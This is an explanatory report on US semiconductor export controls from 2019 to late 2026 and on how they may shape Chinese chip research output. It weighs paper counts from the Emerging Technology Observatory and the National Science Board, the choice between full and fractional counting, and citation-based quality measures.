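# US Chip Export Controls and Chinese Semiconductor Research Output

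## What the chip controls restrict and how they could affect research

US chip export controls require a licence to send certain chips, chip-making machines, software or technical knowledge to China or to particular Chinese organisations. Officials often refuse these licences. In May 2019 the United States restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, and in October 2022 it restricted advanced chips and the means of making them for all of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. BIS said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* that the 2022 rules were meant to limit China's ability to buy and make high-end chips with military uses.

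Over the same years, Chinese institutions became the largest producers of published chip research, and some observers concluded that the controls had spurred this growth. Counting papers can show that output grew, but the cause is harder to establish, because China had set out to build its own chip industry long before 2019 and because the controls could increase or reduce research depending on what laboratories lost access to and when.

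### From design to finished chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries up to many billions of transistors, which are microscopic switches, and the wiring between them. Engineers use a specialised programming language to describe what the circuit should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software translates the description into a layout of transistors and wires. The software also simulates the layout so that engineers can check its speed and power use before anyone pays for manufacturing. Most EDA software comes from Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, a German-owned business that began in Oregon.

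A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds the chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and coat the film with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer onto the coating, other machines etch that pattern into the film, and inspection tools look for defects. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times, which takes about three months for an advanced chip. A packaging plant cuts the wafer into individual chips, adds their external electrical connections and tests them. The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and labels it with a length, such as 7 nanometres. A smaller number means denser transistors.

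China depends on foreign suppliers at most of these steps. The most advanced nodes need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells commercially, and Dutch export policy has kept them out of China. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan sell many of the machines for the other steps. Chip designers without their own fabs mostly send their advanced designs to TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Dohmen (2025), who studies Chinese technology at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that Chinese plants still relied heavily on foreign equipment. Dohmen also reported that Chinese manufacturers could produce 7-nanometre chips, but with yields (the share of chips that work) far below the industry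 standard.

A research group needs only part of this chain, so the same export rule can stop one laboratory's work without affecting another's. A university team that designs circuits needs EDA software and a place on a shared production run, in which a fab puts several customers' designs on one wafer. A team that studies a new transistor material makes a few devices with small laboratory tools and does not need a production lithography machine. A team that works on simulation or on chips for artificial intelligence may need only software and many graphics processors, the chips from Nvidia and AMD that do most AI computing.

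### The controls from 2019 to December 2026

Some of BIS's rules apply to a type of product and a country of destination, whoever the buyer is, while others apply to buyers named on the Entity List, a public register of foreign companies, universities, research institutes and individuals. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), the list began in February 1997 as a way to keep goods out of programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened. An organisation can be listed without having broken any export rule if a committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy judges that its activities run against US national security or foreign policy interests.

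Suppliers need a licence to send a listed organisation items that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces. These are roughly goods and technology of US origin, foreign goods with enough US content, and some foreign goods that depend on US technology or tools. Each entry has its own licence requirement, and some cover only part of this range. Officials usually review applications under a "presumption of denial", which means they start from refusal. US companies may still buy from the organisation, and a listing does not automatically apply to subsidiaries that are legally separate companies.

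When BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, it required a licence for every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial and no exceptions, and applied the same terms to 68 Huawei affiliates outside the United States. In 2020 it extended the requirement to chips that foreign fabs made for Huawei with US technology, which ended Huawei's supply from TSMC. Dohmen records that BIS also added the supercomputer maker Sugon and the processor designer Hygon to the list in 2019, the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2022, the processor designer Loongson in 2023 and the University of Science and Technology of China in 2024. Because these dates differ, researchers can compare listed institutions with those not yet listed.

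The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole, whereas earlier controls had applied to named buyers. *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), a summary by the law firm Covington, lists three targets in China: access to advanced computing chips, the building and upkeep of supercomputers, and the manufacture of advanced semiconductors. For processors, "advanced" manufacturing meant roughly the 16- and 14-nanometre generation and anything denser, and BIS set separate limits for memory chips. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* includes restrictions on the activities of "US persons" among the four parts of the package. Under these restrictions, an American engineer needed a licence to help a Chinese fab make advanced chips, even if no American goods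 were involved.

Nvidia responded by making versions of its AI chips for China with the data links between chips slowed to just under the legal limit. In October 2023 BIS replaced the limit on links with limits on computing performance, which also covered the new versions. Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that this left US vendors to either apply for a licence or throttle the chip before shipping. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that fell below the new thresholds. A companion rule in October 2023 revised the controls on manufacturing equipment, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls that year. Dohmen judged these joint controls on equipment more effective than the controls on chips.

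In December 2024 BIS filled gaps in its controls on chip manufacturing. It restricted 24 more types of chip-making equipment, three types of software for developing or producing chips, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps AI processors supplied with data. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List and applied US rules to more equipment made abroad.

The US then introduced several controls that it later dropped or suspended. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Washington halted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, and Becher recounts that it later added a 15% fee on the sales. The Commerce Department began requiring licences for EDA software to China in late May and withdrew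 the requirement in early July. A rule of 30 September 2025 extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS suspended the rule that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, which had sought 3.4 million, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The number of chips that arrived may be well below the number approved, since Beijing has warned Chinese companies against buying American chips.

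The latest tightening came on 15 November 2026, when BIS (2026) released a rule on remote access. Until then, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in data centres outside China, and some had trained AI models this way in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (AsiaOne, 2026). Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing capacity, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which score just under 16,000 units each. Centres that already serve Chinese customers above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. The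 rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand (US companies there are exempt), makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign fabs, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for supplying US computing power to Chinese customers. Licences for Nvidia's H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, were still in force at the start of December. Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial*, estimated that withdrawing those licences and strictly enforcing the other controls would increase the US lead over Chinese firms in available computing power in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. The level of restriction on Chinese laboratories has thus never been fixed,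 and a study that treats the controls as constant from October 2022 onwards simplifies a good deal.

### Why Chinese laboratories may still publish

None of these rules prohibits Chinese scientists from publishing papers or journals from printing them. Section 734.8 of the EAR, BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, excludes from the regulations any technology or software that results from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and which they have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. It can be applied as well as basic, so the design of a new circuit can qualify. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* distinguish it from proprietary research and from industrial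 development and production. Research that the researchers intended to publish still qualifies if every journal rejects the manuscript.

Two notes to the section explain its limits. Controlled technology supplied for the research remains controlled, even if the results will be public. If the researchers later decide to keep a result private, it becomes subject to the EAR, provided it falls within US jurisdiction.

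If an American company and a university on the Entity List study a new kind of memory cell together, they can discuss the results and publish them jointly without a licence. The company may need a licence to send the university a measuring instrument or confidential data on its manufacturing process. BIS takes much the same position in its guidance on listed universities. It adds that a university's licence requirements cover its employees but not its students, though the rules on releasing controlled technology to foreign nationals still apply to students.

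The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body based in New York State, runs many of the main journals and conferences on chips. Soon after Huawei's listing, it barred the company's employees from editing and reviewing papers. Chinese scientists protested, and the IEEE asked the US government what the law required. The government replied that export controls do not apply to the IEEE's publishing, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process*. On 2 June, the IEEE issued guidance that let employees of listed organisations submit articles, speak at open conferences, edit and review (IEEE, 2019). It still excluded them from technical discussions behind closed doors, according to a set of questions and answers it published the same day (IEEE, 2019). The ban lasted less than two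 weeks, but it went further than the law required, and cautious universities and companies can do the same.

### Five channels from the controls to papers

If the rules don't restrict publishing, they can change the number and kind of papers only indirectly, in at least five possible ways. Some would raise the number of Chinese papers and others would lower it, so a rising total alone doesn't show whether the controls helped or hurt. Each effect would appear in different data and after a different delay. The delays given below are rough estimates based on the publication lag, which is the time between starting research and publishing it. This lag is about a year for a simulation study and often two or three years for a chip that a team must design, have manufactured and measure.

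| Channel | Expected effect on Chinese chip papers | Expected delay | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost inputs | Fewer papers, or papers on less advanced chips | Two to four years, longer where stockpiles last | Papers that report working chips, by process node; output of listed institutions against similar unlisted ones |
| State funding and demand for substitutes | More papers | Two to five years | Funding acknowledgements; papers on equipment, materials and design software; company authors |
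| Lost foreign co-authors | Fewer joint papers; effect on the total unclear | One to three years | Authors' addresses |
| Change of topic | Little change in the total, a different mix | One to three years | Share of papers in each subject, against the same share elsewhere |
| Secrecy | Fewer papers, or papers with less detail | Months to a year | Patents and products with no matching papers |

The controls aim to deprive Chinese researchers of inputs. A team that loses its design software, its access to a foreign fab or its supply of graphics processors must do less research or use older technology. The loss should be greatest for circuits at advanced nodes and for research that needs a lot of AI computing. The number of papers may not fall much, because a team that can no longer have a 5-nanometre chip made may publish a paper on a 28-nanometre one instead. A count of working chips by node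 would show that change even if the number of papers stayed the same.

The controls could take a long time to affect research. In February 2025 Dohmen expected the AI chips that Chinese companies had bought before the controls to last them for the next few years, and noted that manufacturers had also stockpiled equipment. Legal imports of weaker chips, smuggling and rented computing abroad further reduced the loss. If that is right, many papers published by 2026 come from laboratories that had not yet felt the full shortage, so the absence of a fall in output so far is weak evidence that the controls do not harm research. The Chinese government has also pressed companies to go without American chips, so the controls would not be the cause of every shortage.

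**State funding and demand for substitutes.** People who think the controls spurred Chinese research usually have this channel in mind. It includes both government funding and market demand. Dohmen argues that before the controls, Beijing was working against commercial incentives. Chinese fabs preferred foreign machines because they were better and more reliable, Chinese designers preferred fabs in Taiwan and South Korea, and customers preferred Nvidia's chips. The controls cut off these foreign options and sent buyers to Chinese suppliers, who can spend the revenue on research and development. Papers resulting from this channel should be concentrated in areas where China lacked its own products, especially manufacturing equipment and design software, and more of them should have authors from companies.

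The clearest figures for public money are those for the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, through which the central government, state banks and state companies invest in chip firms. It raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014 and about 204 billion in its second in 2019. The third, in May 2024, has a registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), about as much as the first two combined. Total public support is larger, because it also includes local government funds, tax relief and cheap loans, for which no reliable total exists. The fund buys shares in companies rather than awarding grants to laboratories, so its size overstates the money for research. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs laboratories, has an annual budget of around $23.5 billion, but that covers 115 institutes across all the sciences.

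China's 2006 national plan already gave priority to "indigenous innovation", and both the industrial programme *Made in China 2025* and the first round of the Big Fund came before Huawei's listing. Research paid for by this older money would have appeared with or without the controls, so only the extra money that Beijing spent because of the controls counts as part of their effect. The third round of the Big Fund is the most likely example of such spending. With a delay of two years or more between funding and publication, few papers that depend on it could have come out before the middle of 2026. Most of the growth in paper counts from 2019 to 2023 must therefore have another cause.

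Chinese researchers could lose foreign co-authors even though joint fundamental research with a listed university needs no licence. BIS treats any dealings with a listed organisation as a "red flag" that calls for extra checks, and a foreign university's lawyers may decide that the project is not worth the trouble. Existing projects continue for a while and their papers take time to get through review, so the number of joint papers should fall gradually over one to three years. Joint research also came under pressure from the US Justice Department's "China Initiative", a 2018–2022 programme of prosecutions that reached many academics, and from the pandemic, which stopped most travel between the two countries. A fall in joint papers after 2019 should therefore be compared with the trend in fields that the chip controls did not cover.

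When Chinese and American researchers stop working together, the effect on China's paper total depends partly on how papers are counted. Full counting gives each country one credit for every paper on which it has an author, while fractional counting divides a single credit among the countries. If a Chinese and an American researcher who used to write one paper a year together now write one each, China's full count stays at one but its fractional count doubles from a half to one, even though the Chinese researcher publishes no more than before. If the Chinese researcher cannot do the work alone and publishes nothing, both counts fall to zero. Citations may fall in either case, since papers by international teams tend to reach more readers.

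Researchers who cannot get the newest equipment may choose problems that do not need it. They can try to improve chips without shrinking silicon transistors by working on photonics (computing or communicating with light), neuromorphic computing (imitating how nerve cells signal), materials other than silicon, or ways to stack or join several chips. Laboratories can do much of this work with modest tools. Dohmen points to chiplets, weaker chips packaged together to perform like a stronger one, which Chinese companies increasingly use to get round the restrictions. Engineers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, similarly worked on faster communication between chips and cheaper training methods for models that had to run on limited hardware.

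The total number of papers would change little, since researchers leave one subject as they enter another. The mix of subjects would change within one to three years, because a simulation study or a laboratory device takes less time than a new factory. But photonics and new materials have attracted researchers in many countries for reasons unrelated to export controls, such as the rising cost of shrinking transistors. If the controls caused a shift, these subjects' share of papers should have risen faster in China after the controls than in, say, South Korea or Germany.

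**Greater secrecy.** A company that has found a way around a restriction has good reason to keep it secret, since a paper naming its methods or suppliers might prompt BIS to close the loophole. The Chinese government may also want sensitive results kept inside the country. The US exclusion, however, encourages joint projects to publish, because they avoid the licence rules only as long as the partners intend to publish. Withholding a manuscript takes effect immediately, so this channel should affect research output faster than the others, within months or a year.

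Secrecy is also the hardest effect to observe, because researchers cannot count papers that were never published. They can look instead for patents with no related articles, authors who stop publishing but keep their posts, and products more advanced than anything in the literature. In 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, and outsiders learned how advanced the chip was when the Canadian firm TechInsights took the phone apart. The controls are most restrictive in advanced-node manufacturing, where Chinese firms also benefit most from secrecy, so paper counts are likely to understate Chinese work there more than in circuit design or materials science.

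## Counting chip research papers by country

In March 2025 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published *The state of global chip research*. The report covers about 475,000 papers on chip design and fabrication released between 2018 and 2023. Of these, 34% had at least one author at a Chinese institution, 18% had one in Europe and 15% had one in the United States.

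Analysts have to compile their own counts of chip papers by country because there is no official register. They collect records of as many papers as they can, pick out the ones about chips, work out where each author was employed, and decide how to credit papers with authors in several countries. Their choices at each step can change a country's total substantially, and sometimes its rank.

### Collecting the papers

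The Observatory starts from its Merged Academic Corpus, a database of more than 280 million articles in every field. A full record contains a paper's title, abstract, year, authors and their employers, and the works it cites. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the corpus lists five sources: OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, The Lens, Papers with Code and the preprint server arXiv. The same paper often appears in several of them, so software searches for duplicates. It treats two records as one paper if they match on at least two of the title, abstract, reference list and DOI (a permanent code that identifies an article). One match is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also agree. The software misses some duplicates, for instance when two databases hold the abstract in different languages, and the paper is then counted twice.

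The National Science Board, which reports to the US president and Congress on the state of science, counts semiconductor papers using a more selective source, Scopus. Elsevier, which owns this commercial database, vets journals and conferences before admitting them. Government statisticians leave out working papers and then remove journals and proceedings that lack proper peer review. According to the Board's *Technical Appendix* (2025), this filter removed about 13% of India's papers and 7% of China's between 2008 and 2023, across all fields of science. In materials science, which overlaps with chip research, it removed 21%. The Observatory's corpus includes preprints and working papers, so it probably contains more weak papers than the Board's, and they may raise India's total the most.

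Databases also take time to add new papers. The Observatory warns that its figures for the most recent two years may be materially incomplete. Yearly counts can therefore appear to fall in those years even when a field is growing.

### Picking out the papers about chips

The simplest way to find chip papers is to search titles and abstracts for words such as "transistor" or "lithography". The Emerging Technology Observatory's *New features* calls this approach "brittle", because analysts may overlook an important word and researchers' vocabulary changes over time. A search can also return papers on other subjects, since biologists, for example, use "chip" for a small glass plate that tests blood.

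Analysts can instead count every paper from a fixed list of journals or conferences. Anyone can repeat such a count, but it omits relevant work published elsewhere, and the choice of list affects how countries rank. The Berlin think tank interface counted papers at a set of chip conferences over 25 years and found that the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Belgium had contributed to around 75% of them. China was not among the five leaders, partly because much of the period came before its rise, and partly because leading conferences accept few papers and attract many from companies, whereas broad databases contain mostly university work.

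A third method groups papers that cite one another. It can find relevant papers that don't use the expected words, but the groups do not correspond neatly to topics, as Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*.

Aiken and colleagues, who work on the Observatory's data, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a large language model, to classify the papers. Software first scores every paper against 19 broad subjects. It keeps those that have chemistry, engineering, physics or materials science among their three highest scores, date from 2010 or later, and have an English title or abstract. The language model then reads the title and abstract and writes a one-sentence summary of the paper's motivation, problem and methods. In response to a second prompt, it decides from that summary whether the work is relevant to chip design and fabrication. Computer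 science is not one of the four qualifying subjects, so the first step could exclude a paper on design software that does not also score highly for engineering.

Aiken and colleagues tested the classifier on a random sample of papers that people had labeled. Of the papers it selected, 86% were about chips (a precision of 0.86), and it found 73% of the chip papers in the sample (a recall of 0.73). If those rates hold for the 475,000 papers in the Observatory's report, about 408,000 of them are about chips (475,000 × 0.86), and the corpus contains about 560,000 chip papers (408,000 ÷ 0.73). The published total would then be about 15% too low.

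Errors of this size matter less for a comparison between countries if the classifier makes them equally often for each country. Aiken and colleagues report one precision and one recall for the whole field, so their test doesn't show whether this is true. Materials research gives some reason to doubt it. Several of the ten most-cited papers in the Observatory's chip collection concern two-dimensional materials such as graphene and MXenes, which are also used in batteries and sensors. If the classifier tends to count papers about those other uses as chip research, and Chinese laboratories write an unusually large share of them, the method exaggerates China's share of chip research.

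The National Science Board counted all papers in Scopus that Elsevier's software had tagged with any of 89 concepts whose names include "semiconductors". This definition probably covers more of the physics of semiconductor materials and less circuit design than the Observatory's.

### Assigning papers to countries

Both organisations assign a paper to countries by its authors' workplaces, not their nationality. A Chinese citizen working at Stanford counts for the United States, and a professor who moves from Texas to Tokyo counts for Japan on papers published from the new job. The Observatory's software looks up each employer's name in a public register of research organisations and takes the country from there. It cannot always find one. Across the whole corpus, 21% of articles list no author, and 28% of the distinct organisations have no known country. The Emerging Technology Observatory's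 *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, the online tool that displays these counts, explains that papers missing this information stay in the world total but may not count for any country.

Many papers have authors in more than one country. Analysts can either give each country a full credit for such a paper (full counting) or divide one credit among the countries (fractional counting). They can divide it equally or in proportion to the number of authors in each country. The table applies all three rules to three invented papers.

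| Paper and its authors | Full counting | Fractional, by author | Fractional, by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A: two in China | China 1 | China 1 | China 1 |
| Paper B: one in the US, one in Germany | US 1, Germany 1 | US 0.5, Germany 0.5 | US 0.5, Germany 0.5 |
| Paper C: one in the US, three in South Korea | US 1, South Korea 1 | US 0.25, South Korea 0.75 | US 0.5, South Korea 0.5 |
| Total | US 2, China 1, Germany 1, South Korea 1 | China 1, US 0.75, South Korea 0.75, Germany 0.5 | China 1, US 1, Germany 0.5, South Korea 0.5 |

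The United States leads under full counting, China leads when authors share the credit, and the two tie when countries share it equally. The full counts add up to five, although there are only three papers. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) notes that this is a common criticism of full counting, but adds that full and fractional counting can be seen as measuring different things. Full counting measures how many papers a country took part in, while fractional counting is closer to how much of the work it did.

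The choice between full and fractional counting has changed country rankings. *India's rank and global share in scientific research* (2020) compares the two methods using US government figures for all fields of science in 2016. India came fifth under full counting and third under fractional counting. Britain, third under full counting, ranked lower under fractional counting, as did other countries whose researchers often publish with foreign colleagues. In *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015), Waltman and van Eck tested seven variants, including two that give all the credit to the country of the first or the corresponding author.

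The Observatory uses full counting throughout. The National Science Board uses fractional counting by author for a country's output and full counting for international collaboration. In 2023, 51% of US semiconductor papers had a foreign co-author, compared with 17% of China's, according to the Board's *Semiconductor Research Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2025). Fractional counting therefore lowers the American total more than the Chinese one.

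### China's lead from 2018 to 2023

Pandey's *Global Trends on Chip Design and Fabrication-Related Research* reproduces the Observatory's country figures that underlie the March 2025 report. The growth column compares 2023 with 2018.

| Country | Papers, 2018–2023 | Share of world total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 160,852 | 34% | +41% |
| United States | 71,688 | 15% | −17% |
| India | 39,709 | 8% | +26% |
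| Japan | 30,401 | 6% | −17% |
| South Korea | 28,345 | 6% | +6% |
| Germany | 25,411 | 5% | −4% |
| Taiwan | 14,202 | 3% | +1% |

China published more papers than the United States, India and Japan combined, and its share was even higher among the most-cited tenth of papers, at 50%. Chip research grew by 8%, more slowly than AI research. Most of the growth came from China and India, while output in most other countries shrank.

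If output changed by the same amount each year, these figures imply that China published roughly 22,000 chip papers in 2018 and 31,000 in 2023, a gain of about 9,000. The world total rose by only about 6,000, so the number of papers without a Chinese author must have fallen by about 3,000. Part of that fall may come from incomplete records for 2023, which was still recent when the Observatory made its count. Most of the period came before the October 2022 rules, so the six-year total cannot show their effect.

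Nine of the ten institutions with the most papers were Chinese. The Chinese Academy of Sciences led with 14,387, followed by the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences with 7,849. The exception, France's Centre National de la Recherche Scientifique, came third with 5,446. The ranking favours countries that organise research in very large bodies. The Chinese academy has more than a hundred institutes and the French centre runs laboratories across France, whereas American research is spread over many universities. The academy also runs the university in second place, and a paper that lists both counts once for each. Even without these two, the top ten included seven Chinese universities, from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, with 5,237 papers, to Peking University, with 3,433.

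### The longer trend and a newer release

The National Science Board, whose figures go back further, counted 2,099 semiconductor papers by authors in China in 2002 and 6,467 by authors in the United States. China overtook the United States in 2011, eight years before the US restricted sales to Huawei. American output peaked at 8,460 papers in 2018 and fell to 5,857 in 2023. By then China had reached 38,209, or 42% of the world's 91,631 papers, and India was second with 9,813. The Board's *International Collaboration in Semiconductor Research* (2026) puts the 2024 world total above 100,000 and China's share at 44%, which implies at least 44,000 Chinese papers.

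The Board's figures for 2023 show 6.5 Chinese papers for every American one, while the Observatory's growth rates imply a ratio of about three to one. Fractional counting explains only some of the difference. If each country earned half the credit for its international papers, full counting would give China about 41,800 papers and the United States about 7,900, which is still more than five to one. The rest must come from differences in the databases and in what each organisation counts as chip research. One possible reason is that China's lead is larger in semiconductor materials and physics than in chip design and manufacture.

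A newer release of the Research Almanac has far lower totals. For 2019 to 2024, the Emerging Technology Observatory lists 20,786 papers for China, 12,187 for the United States and 11,906 for India. China's share of the world total is 22% instead of 34%, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences has 748 papers instead of 14,387. The two releases share five of their six years, so a real change in research cannot explain the drop.

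The most likely cause is a change of method. In October 2025 the Observatory updated its data sources, the software that identifies institutions and the models that score papers by subject. It no longer uses Web of Science, a large commercial database that Aiken and colleagues listed among their sources in 2024. It is not clear which of these changes removed so many papers, so the difference between the two releases is not a reliable measure of a trend.

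In the new release, output also fell between 2019 and 2024 in all ten leading countries, including by 25% in China, 53% in the United States and 60% in India. Incomplete records for 2024 would lower the count in every country, and the National Science Board's world total rose between 2023 and 2024, so the 25% drop is poor evidence that the controls reduced Chinese research. China still ranks first in the new release, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the method.

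### What the counts leave out

The Observatory excludes papers with neither an English title nor an English abstract. This lowers the totals of countries whose researchers often publish in their own language, especially China and Japan. The corpus also lacks many journals published in China, because Chinese policies have made their data hard to obtain from abroad. China's lead in the number of papers is therefore probably larger than the Observatory's figures show. The effect on growth is less certain, because when a Chinese team switches from a Chinese-language journal to an English-language one, its papers enter the count and China's output seems to rise even if the team does no more research.

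Paper counts also leave out patents. Companies often patent an invention without describing it in a journal, so the counts understate research from countries where companies do much of it, such as the United States, Japan and South Korea. But Chinese companies and universities also file many patents, so including patents would not necessarily reduce China's lead.

The largest gap in the counts is unpublished company research. Pandey reports that 8% of the papers in the Observatory's collection had an author from a company. That is nearly three times the average for all fields, but it is a small share for a technology that companies develop and manufacture. According to Asia Times, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had 611 papers in six years and Samsung had 1,940. Peking University had more than the two companies combined. The Star's *Chinese universities are dominating global research on chips,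 US report says* (2025) reports that, according to the Observatory's lead analyst, the papers mainly capture emerging chip technology and not commercial advances.

Leaving out unpublished company research probably makes China look stronger than it is, since most of the leading companies in advanced chip manufacturing and equipment are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Chinese companies such as Huawei and SMIC also keep results to themselves, which offsets some of this bias. If they have become more secretive since 2019, the counts miss a larger share of their recent research than of their earlier research, and so understate its growth.

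## Measuring the quality of chip research

A count of chip papers gives a routine result the same weight as one that changes how engineers build chips. Analysts usually measure quality with citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones. A paper that many researchers cite has at least caught their attention and has often helped their work. How China and the United States compare depends heavily on how analysts use the citations. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's data for 2018 to 2023, China leads by more than two to one on one measure, the two countries are level on another, and the United States leads on a third.

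### Citation measures

Analysts can calculate each of these measures for a country, a university or a company.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Citations per paper | Citations to the country's papers ÷ number of its papers |
| Share of top-decile papers | The country's top-decile papers ÷ the world's top-decile papers |
| Top-decile rate | The country's top-decile papers ÷ all the country's papers |
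| Field-weighted citation impact | Average, over the country's papers, of actual citations ÷ expected citations |

Citations per paper is an average, so a few highly cited papers can raise it a great deal. It also favours older papers, which have had more time to be cited, and crowded fields, where there are more authors to cite each paper.

A top-decile paper is one of the 10% most cited in its field and publication year. Each paper is compared only with papers of the same age, so recent work is at no disadvantage. A paper with 5,000 citations counts no more than one that just passes the threshold. If a country published more papers of the same quality, its share of the world's top-decile papers would rise, but its top-decile rate, the percentage of its own papers that are top-decile, would stay about the same. For the world as a whole, the rate is 10% by definition.

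Field-weighted citation impact (FWCI) compares each paper with the average for papers of the same field, year and type. For a country with N papers,

FWCI = (1/N) × (c₁/e₁ + c₂/e₂ + … + c_N/e_N)

where c is the number of citations to a paper and e is the average number for comparable papers. Suppose a laboratory publishes a materials paper with 30 citations in a field that averages 40, and a circuit paper with 12 citations in a field that averages 8. The ratios are 0.75 and 1.5, so the laboratory scores 1.125, or 12.5% above the world average of 1.0. The materials paper has more citations, but the circuit paper did better by the standards of its field. Stahlschmidt and Hinze (2018), in *The dynamically changing publication universe as a reference point*, use the same kind of formula under the name "mean normalised citation score".

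### Chinese and American papers in the Observatory's data

Authors at Chinese institutions contributed to 50% of top-decile chip papers, US authors to 22% and European authors to 17%, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. The eight institutions with the most top-decile papers were all Chinese. But American papers averaged 17.6 citations and Chinese papers 14.8, so Pandey concludes that China's influence does not yet match that of the United States.

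Both results can be true because China published many more papers. The Observatory found about 475,000 chip papers, so the top decile contains about 47,500.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, 2018–2023 | 160,852 | 71,688 |
| Share of top-decile papers | 50% | 22% |
| Top-decile papers (share × 47,500) | 23,750 | 10,450 |
| Top-decile rate | 14.8% | 14.6% |
| Citations per paper | 14.8 | 17.6 |

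Chinese and American chip papers were about equally likely to reach the top decile. China published 2.24 times as many papers as the United States and had 2.27 times as many in the top decile, so its lead in top papers comes almost entirely from volume. Europe published 18% of all papers and 17% of those in the top decile, which means about 9.4% of its papers reached the top decile.

The Observatory rounds its shares to whole numbers, so the gap between China's 14.8% and the US's 14.6% is within rounding error. A reported US share of 22% could be anything from 21.5% to 22.5%, which puts the US rate between 14.2% and 14.9%. Pandey's exact count of 23,520 Chinese top-decile papers lowers the Chinese rate to 14.6%.

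Joint papers also affect the comparison, because the Observatory's full counting credits a paper with Chinese and American authors to both countries. International papers tend to attract more citations and make up a larger part of American output, so they probably raise the American rate more. The National Science Board counted nearly 27,000 semiconductor papers with authors in both countries between 2002 and 2024. If 10,000 such papers fell within the Observatory's six years and a quarter of them reached the top decile, the American rate without them would be 12.9% and the Chinese rate 14.1%. Both assumptions are guesses, but the calculation shows that China could lead in the work each country does without the other even if the overall rates are equal.

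The American lead in average citations is partly due to the age of the papers. Chinese output grew over the period while American output shrank, so if both changed steadily, the average Chinese paper was about four months newer than the average American one and had less time to collect citations. If citations also build up in proportion to age, Chinese papers as old as the American ones would have averaged about 16 citations, which would close roughly two-fifths of the gap. The rest must come from how citations are spread among papers. The United States may have more papers with exceptionally many citations, or China may have more with very few.

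China has a large body of less influential work. Tsinghua University averaged 29.1 citations per chip paper, Peking University 24.9 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences 24.5, all well above the American average. The nine Chinese institutions among the world's ten largest publishers averaged about 23. Chinese papers as a whole averaged 14.8, so those from all other Chinese institutions must have averaged about 12. American research presumably has its own gap between leading universities and the rest, so China's isn't necessarily wider.

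A more serious problem is that the Observatory ranks all the chip papers of a year together, so a paper on an amplifier circuit competes with a graphene paper that battery and sensor researchers may also cite. A field-weighted measure would compare each paper with others in its own field, such as circuits or materials. If Chinese laboratories do relatively more materials research than American ones, it would probably lower China's standing.

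The newer, much smaller release of the Emerging Technology Observatory's almanac gives some reason to take this problem seriously. It includes 1,719 top-decile papers from the United States and 1,679 from China, or about 18% each. Of all American papers, 14.1% are in the top decile, close to the earlier share, but only 8.1% of Chinese papers are. American papers average 3.9 citations and Chinese papers 2.5.

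The change in data and methods that shrank the release probably caused this too. The new method may leave out many highly cited Chinese papers on materials. The very low citation averages could also mean that the new release has less complete citation records. Either way, the finding that Chinese and American papers are equally likely to reach the top decile depends on which papers count as chip research.

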